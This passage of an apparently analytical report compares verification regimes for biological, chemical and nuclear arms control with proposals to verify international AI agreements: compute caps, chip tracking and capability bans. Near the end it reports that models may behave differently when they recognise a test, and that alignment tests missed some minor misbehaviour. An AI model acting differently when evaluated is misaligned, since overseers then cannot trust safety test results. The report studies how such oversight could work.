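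Counting material is also much less informative for biological weapons than for chemical ones. Inspectors can compare the weight of a chemical entering a factory with the weight leaving it, but bacteria multiply, so a stolen or hidden vial can become a large stock within weeks. Newer factories use disposable equipment and can switch products quickly. Around 2000, an American defence agency built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial equipment, for about $1.6 million, and grew a harmless relative of anthrax there. The agency wanted to know whether such a plant could be detected, but a foreign inspector would have struggled to tell that its purpose was defensive.

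Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that governments never tried hard enough to find out what verification was possible. By their account, the American administration was divided in 2001 over whether verification was impossible, and nobody seriously studied alternatives to the protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) describes how the next president also passed over a protocol. The American position was convenient for some other governments, which had seemed to stall during the negotiations but became keen supporters of verification once the United States had made it unlikely.

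The best evidence that inspections can work comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could search almost anywhere in the country. They asked foreign suppliers for sales records and learned that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, many times what its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors got this access only after Iraq's military defeat, and they still needed four years to get the admission.

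Visits to Biopreparat support the same conclusion. British and American experts toured four of its institutes in January 1991 and saw equipment, including a chamber for testing explosive devices, that convinced them the programme was offensive. Pasechnik had told them what to look for.

The sceptics are probably right about small programmes and about research, where the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Their argument is much weaker for production on the Soviet or Iraqi scale. Inspections would have made such programmes riskier to run, even without guaranteeing detection, which the chemical treaty's inspectors cannot guarantee either. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) makes the related point that some aspects of compliance are easier to verify than others.

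So the technical problems explain why verification would be incomplete, but having no inspections at all was a political choice. The parties could reopen the question at modest cost. Revill and colleagues suggest repeating the VEREX study, since commercial satellites in the early 1990s could distinguish only objects about 5 to 10 metres across and today's are far better. The International Science Council (2025) has proposed that governments agree in advance which events should trigger an investigation.

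### Reporting outbreaks within 24 hours

The International Health Regulations (IHR) contain the kind of specific duty that the BWC lacks. They bind nearly every country, and the current version dates from 2005, after China concealed the early spread of the disease SARS. A government must assess any urgent health event within 48 hours of hearing about it. It then asks four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
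- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notification. The duty applies whatever the cause, including a laboratory leak or an attack.

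A 24-hour deadline is hard to check because the 24 hours begin only once officials have assessed the event, and outsiders rarely know when that was. A government can delay the deadline by not looking closely. The deadline is still far more definite than the wording on AI incidents in the November 2026 Paris Call for AI safety and security, which sets no deadline.

The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, which is a partial remedy. It learned of the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. The rules required an initial reply within 24 hours, and China provided information on 3 January. The WHO had no right to send a team without China's consent.

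Compliance with the longer-term duties has also been poor. Governments had until 2012 to build the laboratories and surveillance systems needed to detect outbreaks. Only about a fifth reported having done so by then, and about a third by 2014. Many could not afford it, so the failures do not show bad faith.

Governments that report promptly can suffer for it. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 created a committee to help countries carry out the regulations, but it has no power to impose penalties.

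### Consent before shipment

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, covers living organisms modified with modern biotechnology. If a company wants to export modified maize seed for planting in a country that has never received it, the importing government must first get a detailed notification. That government has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and normally 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to allow the import. Silence does not count as consent. In effect, the rule is a conditional prohibition that each importing country can lift for itself.

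This arrangement lets governments disagree about modified crops without agreeing on a worldwide ban. More than 170 governments have joined, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all large crop exporters, have not. It also helps that seed shipments pass through customs, where officials can ask for the papers.

The consent procedure has wide exceptions. Maize grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter information-sharing system, even though it is the same organism as the seed. Organisms bound for a sealed laboratory are also exempt. The protocol was mainly a response to worries about crops and wildlife, so a dangerous virus that stays in a laboratory may never need another country's consent.

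### Laboratory containment

Laboratories that handle such viruses follow a system of four containment levels, usually called biosafety levels. The requirements become stricter as the microbes become more dangerous:

| Level | Typical microbe | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory bacteria | Basic hygiene at an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that creates droplets |
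| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows inward, and filters on the exhaust |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply, or fully enclosed cabinets |

Biosafety levels are easy to update because no treaty fixes them. The WHO publishes guidance, and national authorities decide what to make compulsory. In 2020 the WHO moved away from rigid levels and towards assessing the risk of each procedure. The disadvantage is that standards and inspections differ between countries, and no international body can close an unsafe laboratory.

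The safety of even a well-built laboratory depends on how its staff work. In 2004, two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS after colleagues took virus they had not properly killed into a less secure laboratory. The infection spread outside the institute, and one researcher's mother died.

### How Asilomar replaced a moratorium with rules

An argument among biologists in the 1970s did much to shape containment levels. Scientists had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, is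 related to strains that live in the human gut, and nobody knew whether modified bacteria might escape and spread.

The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed special ventilation or sealed cabinets. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, also promoted the use of weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to postpone a few experiments, including those with the most dangerous pathogens.

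The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as evidence accumulated. In one set of tests, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus.

Several circumstances made this change possible. The moratorium covered a short list of experiments and came with a call for a conference, so researchers were giving up months of work rather than whole careers. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public funding that an agency could withdraw. The biotechnology industry barely existed. Most importantly, scientists could test the feared danger safely on a small scale and loosen the rules when the results were reassuring.

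Even so, enforcement depended heavily on trust. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had approved it. The researchers later destroyed the material, but the public learned of the breach only from the press.

Critics object most strongly that the Asilomar organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up that complaint in 1976 and halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. The panel let the work proceed with extra safeguards, which suggests that wider participation need not have led to a ban. The NIH guidelines also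 did not bind private companies that took no federal money.

Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was building Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme. Containment rules would not have stopped the programme, since a weapons laboratory also has good reason to protect its staff from its microbes.

### An experiment that no treaty covered

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic, but the modified viruses might have caused one if they had escaped.

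The research had a peaceful purpose, so the BWC did not forbid it. There was no outbreak to report under the IHR, and the Cartagena Protocol's consent procedure does not apply to organisms inside a contained laboratory. Both teams, working at high containment levels, could therefore comply with every international rule described here without any foreign government having a say in whether the benefits justified the risk.

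The BWC does not provide evidence of what laboratories are doing, and the biosafety rules set no point at which someone must refuse to let work proceed. Joining them might well make health ministries hesitate to report outbreaks, because a report could start a weapons investigation. When governments negotiated the current IHR, some objected to explicit wording on deliberate releases because they feared that the WHO would become a weapons inspector.

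Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012 and ended it a year later. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous research. The government's decisions had force because it was paying for much of the work. A laboratory with other funding only had to follow its own country's rules.

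## How do nuclear safeguards check a promise not to build weapons?

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) combines a prohibition with a positive obligation, whereas governments have kept the two separate in biology. Most parties to the NPT promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let inspectors check that their civilian uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these checks, which are called nuclear safeguards.

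### The bargain

The treaty treats countries unequally. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) must not give weapons to anyone else or help others to make them, but they could keep their own. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the UN disarmament office's copy of the text, sets two main rules for everyone else:

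- Article II is a prohibition. A party may not manufacture nuclear weapons, acquire them in any other way, or seek help in making them.
- Article III is a positive obligation. A party must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and must bring a detailed agreement with the IAEA into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it.

Article III also prohibits parties from supplying a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards will cover the material.

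Non-nuclear states got several promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. Article V offered them cheap nuclear explosions for civil engineering, an idea that later lost support. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice interpreted Article VI as a duty to achieve disarmament as well as negotiate it. The five nuclear-weapon states still have most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads.

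Inspectors check the non-nuclear states' promise not to build weapons, but nobody checks the promise they received in return, to pursue disarmament, and it has no deadline. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In the five nuclear-weapon states, however, safeguards cover only facilities that those governments chose to offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular sites and materials.

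Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, since military alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discourage governments from starting one.

### From declaration to inspection

Safeguards begin with a declaration in which the government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where the material is, and how each facility is designed. Inspectors compare each facility with its declared design, then choose where to measure material or install equipment.

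The next step is bookkeeping. The operator divides a plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, staff measure what is actually there and calculate a balance:

*material unaccounted for* = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At most power reactors, the fuel comes in countable assemblies, so the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the difference is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether measurement error could explain it.

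At a very large plant, measurement error could explain a large amount of missing material. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and can account for it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms acknowledges that accounting alone is unlikely to reveal a diversion from a plant with a very large throughput.

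Inspectors use seals and cameras to cover the periods between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. Some seals are electronic and log every opening, while others have unique markings that are hard to copy. Cameras and radiation detectors record movements of fuel. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, but they don't treat the break as proof of theft. As long as the seals and cameras keep working, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements, which they call "continuity of knowledge".

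### How much material, and how quickly

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates the conversion time, or how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. Under the IAEA definition given in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of material in roughly that time.

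Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is called "highly enriched" when it is at least 20% uranium-235, though weapons designers prefer about 90%.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
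| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals for metal are lenient, since a cheater might finish the parts weeks before the next inspection. The significant quantities are not especially cautious either, as the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA now sets the frequency of inspections country by country, but it still uses the same significant quantities.

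### How many items to check

Like the inspectors at missile bases under New START, the IAEA's inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a store holds *N* items and the government has falsified *d* of them. If inspectors check *n*, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of failure that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives the number they must check:

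*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

Suppose a store holds 200 containers, and a government would have to empty 10 of them to obtain a significant quantity. If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all 10, *n* is 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 200 × 0.259, which rounds up to 52. Checking about a quarter of the containers therefore gives them a 95% chance of catching the theft. If a single container held a whole significant quantity, *d* would be 1 and they would have to check 190.

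The IAEA accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion when the material is less dangerous. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. A cheater would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies to get 75 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA wants only a 50% chance of detection for this material, so inspectors need to test just five assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, it wants a 90% chance.

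A government could also remove a little material from many containers instead of emptying a few. At plants where this is possible, inspectors test some items only for the presence of nuclear material, measure others to within about 10%, and send small samples to a laboratory that can detect a difference of less than 1%.

Like any check based on declarations, the formula covers only what the government has listed. Inspectors could find all 200 containers in order and still have no chance of discovering a secret store in another city.

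### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and built a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the country. Twice a year they went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed, notes that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors visited.

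After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear activities and to let the IAEA search for undeclared ones. The chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) shows that Iraq's first declarations disclosed little. On 18 April Iraq said it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it sent a list, but according to the American research group FAS, the list covered only material Iraq had already reported under safeguards.

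In late June Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and moved equipment away. The inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by a back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The equipment belonged to a programme to enrich uranium with powerful magnets. Iraq admitted this on 7 July, and the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July.

Iraq had also cheated at a reactor that was under safeguards. A list it handed over in late July confirmed a plan to make uranium fuel in secret, irradiate it in that reactor and extract plutonium from it. An Australian delegate told the IAEA that Iraq's violation was the only one of its kind in the treaty's history.

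The case shows that a clean inspection report meant much less than many governments had assumed. The accounting still had some value. Iraq went to the expense of building a separate supply of weapons material partly because inspectors were watching its declared supply.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fell within its existing powers, but others needed each government's consent, so in May 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol* describes it as voluntary, although the IAEA urges states to adopt it.

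A government that accepts the protocol has to report not only its stocks of nuclear material but also its uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, related research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any of those buildings with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

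Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material. Laboratories can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which may show that somebody enriched uranium in a building, and to what level, even after the enrichment machines are gone.

If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the IAEA finds nothing suspicious, the IAEA can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can normally conclude this only about the material that the state declared. According to the IAEA, 136 states had a protocol by about 2021. Brazil has long declined to sign one, and a government planning a secret programme has a reason to do the same. The protocol also doesn't let inspectors roam freely, so they still need satellite pictures, trade records or intelligence to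 work out where to look.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the deadline. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite pictures showed what looked like two hidden waste stores. When the IAEA demanded access to them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

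In 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it left the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

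Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. It does not have to return equipment or material it acquired as a member. Inspectors had spotted North Korea's false declaration within months, more than a decade before its first bomb test. Other governments had plenty of warning but could not agree on a response that would stop it.

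The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to close this gap by requiring a withdrawing government to give a year's notice and give up the means of pursuing superintelligence. That would help against a government that wanted to leave lawfully, but it's less clear how it would help against one that was already expelling inspectors.

### Iran

Iran is still a party to the NPT, but the IAEA has lost track of its most dangerous material. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

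The IAEA last estimated Iran's near-weapons-grade stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the estimate dates from 13 June 2025 and that the agency cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

Access improved for a while. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, Rafael Grossi (2025), the head of the IAEA, told its board. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it, after which Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

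Inspections have not resumed at the bombed sites. In the quarter before the board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it does not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether it contains nuclear material.

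Grossi has called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, rules out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

According to Grossi, Iran is clearly violating its duty to admit inspectors. Outsiders can't determine whether it is also breaking the ban on building weapons, because the uranium may be under rubble or may have been moved.

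The strikes are also relevant to AI because Scher and colleagues would let parties attack facilities in an emergency. Bombing wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but inspectors now know far less about the uranium than they did before. Attacking a data centre could similarly leave inspectors knowing less about a model if the operator had copied it elsewhere.

### Accidents and peer review

Governments handle the risk of nuclear accidents differently, through two conventions that consist mainly of duties. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. In response, governments completed the first convention, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, within five months. It requires a government to report immediately the time, place and nature of any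 accident whose radiation could matter to another country. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear-weapon states offered to report those voluntarily.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have an independent regulator, assess the safety of its plants and prepare for emergencies. Every three years it submits a report, which the other parties read, question in writing and discuss at a meeting in Vienna. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties. Its closest thing to a ban is a duty to shut down a plant that cannot be made safe, though the government may consider the country's need for electricity when setting the date.

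Peer review is more plausible for accidents than for weapons. A government gains nothing from a reactor fire on its own territory, and a large leak soon shows up on its neighbours' instruments. But a secret bomb is valuable to the government that hides it.

The reviews were not very demanding, despite the parties' shared interests. Japan had taken part in them since 1999, yet when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Switzerland then proposed a binding rule that builders must design new plants to avoid long-term contamination. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration without legal force.

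Sharing safety technology can also be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides because technical help could expose sensitive information.

No AI developer wants to lose control of a model, just as no reactor operator wants a fire. But a developer that skips a slow safety test may get ahead of its competitors, much as a state may gain an advantage by secretly building a bomb. Peer review would probably catch safety problems caused by ignorance more reliably than deliberate corner-cutting.

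### Are chips like uranium?

Al Ramiah and colleagues count the NPT and the IAEA among the models for their proposed "pause button", under which authorities would track AI chips and their users from the factory onward. The comparison holds to some extent because enriched uranium and advanced chips both come from a small number of extremely expensive plants, and inspectors can count both. Chips may even be easier to track, because each can carry a serial number and becomes outdated within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years.

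Critics think the differences matter more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, lists their main objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. It is also digital, which makes it hard to detect. These objections are strongest when set against the individual steps of safeguards:

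| Step in safeguards | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | Physics keeps the first nearly constant, while better algorithms make the second outdated |
| Material balance | Register of chips | A chip can be in only one place, but anyone with a trained model can copy it |
| Particles on surfaces | None | Power use and heat can reveal a large data centre, but not what it computes |
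| Enrichment level | None | Uranium at 60% has few peaceful uses, whereas the same chips can train a banned model or a legal one |

According to the review, an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. Researchers can draw on it for vocabulary, use it to discuss ambitious proposals and learn from it what has failed. One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom the review cites, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

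That is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but not to expect an "IAEA for AI" to work as the original does. The methods that transfer best, such as declarations, serial numbers and seals, deal with physical objects, but the timing of inspections would have to change completely. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper training limit in their draft, in about 28 hours. Monthly visits would be too infrequent for such a cluster, so inspectors would need to monitor it continuously.

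## Which rules on AI could inspectors verify?

A cap on training compute is probably the easiest rule on advanced AI to verify, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. Inspectors could also confirm that a company had tested a model before release, but not that the tests were adequate. Bans on a dangerous capability or a line of research would be much harder to check. A duty to report incidents would depend mostly on how well companies searched their own records.

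Governments have never inspected each other's compliance with rules on AI. The evidence comes from technical studies of what inspectors could do, and from the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let into their offices in late 2026.

### What inspectors could use

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job in two. Inspectors must check that the computing a country declares is really what the country says it is, and that no other large-scale computing is going on, at known data centres or hidden ones. The study covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and it assumes that some governments will try hard to cheat. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle reveal violations without the others:

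| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of their activity for confidential analysis | Governments may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | Needs substantial research |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research, but could suit existing chips |
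| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and trusted computers check the declared work | Both sides must trust a separate set of computers | Needs research, but could suit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
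| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, communications and computers | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that governments could evade the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Governments that signed a treaty now would have to rely on informants, intelligence agencies and inspectors walking around data centres.

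*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated a register of AI chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Governments would report which data centres held AI chips, inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips was there, and cameras would record any chips leaving. New chips would be fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips would be harder to find, since millions were already in use and nobody had kept a central record.

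Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and from a distance those full of AI chips look much like the rest. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. But a site with 10,000 chips could reach the upper training limit in the MIRI draft treaty in little more than a day, so a search would miss many sites capable of reaching that limit.

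Power meters are attractive because they reveal no code. They can show that chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that meters could reliably show what the chips are doing if a government wanted to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like on a meter.

Limits on network connections look more promising. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot only has to send out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up but would not have to see any code.

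Chips might also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show the maximum distance between the chip and that server. The scheme depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and the keys in existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable governments. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure version was at least two years away. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed protection against tampering as an open problem. A separate secure processor, fitted next to the chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

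Whistleblowers and interviews can help verify almost any rule, including rules that have little to do with chips. A defector gave Western governments their best information about the Soviet germ weapons programme. But nobody can predict how often whistleblowers will come forward, especially in a country that punishes them. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can do harm if it leaks secrets, slows innovation or gives too much power to whoever controls the monitoring.

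### A cap on training compute

To show that it had respected a cap, a country would need to account for its chips and for how they spent their time. Researchers call this compute accounting, and it resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant:

*unexplained compute* = number of chips × operations per second × time − verified work

If the unexplained compute is smaller than the cap, the known chips can't have carried out a forbidden run, but the margin for error is small. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The draft's cap of 10²⁴ is about 4% of that, so inspectors would have to verify how the chips used about 96% of that capacity. A cheater might spread the run over a year, and the cap would then be about 0.3% of the operations the chips could perform in that time.

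Operators would have an incentive to declare false jobs to fill the gaps. Inspectors could choose declared jobs at random, much as nuclear inspectors choose containers, and rerun parts of them to check whether the results match. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" and judge that verifying a training cap would be difficult overall.

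A breach could show up as an unregistered cluster, a missing chip or a declared job that gives the wrong result when inspectors repeat it. Much of this evidence is outside the data centre's control, because chipmakers have sales records and electricity companies know roughly how much power each large customer uses. No other rule discussed here has so many independent sources of evidence.

Inspectors would be least likely to find chips that never entered the register. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart don't expect verification to make cheating impossible, so they suggest aiming to make a forbidden run take at least 100 times as long. A month's work would then take more than eight years.

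Inspectors could perfectly verify compliance with a cap that was poorly chosen. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations does not prove that it is safe, and staying under the cap becomes a weaker sign of safety as algorithms improve.

### A ban on a dangerous capability

If an agreement banned models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one convincing demonstration would prove a breach. Compliance would be much harder to prove, because a model that fails to help in a thousand tests might help in the next one.

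The developer has nearly all the evidence until it releases the model. Inspectors would first need to confirm that they were testing the right model, rather than a weaker one. Some AI chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can be set to run only code that both sides have approved. Inspectors could use this area to test a model without being able to copy it, and to check that it was the same model the developer used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this method soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

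A model's abilities depend heavily on the software around it, which may let it search the web, run programs or try a task repeatedly. Having the right model is therefore not enough to establish what it can do. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed out that better surrounding software could let a weak model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A model that complied with the ban could break it days later if somebody wrote a better program to run it.

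Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised this problem in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed.

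Capability thresholds are hard to apply even when the company cooperates. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR reached this tentative view after seeing extensive private data. A treaty body would have to use such a judgement to decide whether a country had broken the law, and a rival government could dispute each step.

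### A ban on a line of research

A research ban would leave inspectors with even less to examine. A new training method can begin as an idea and a few small experiments, which need far fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues had in mind. Chip monitoring would help only once researchers tried the idea at scale. Before that, the evidence would consist of emails, notebooks, code and what the researchers remembered.

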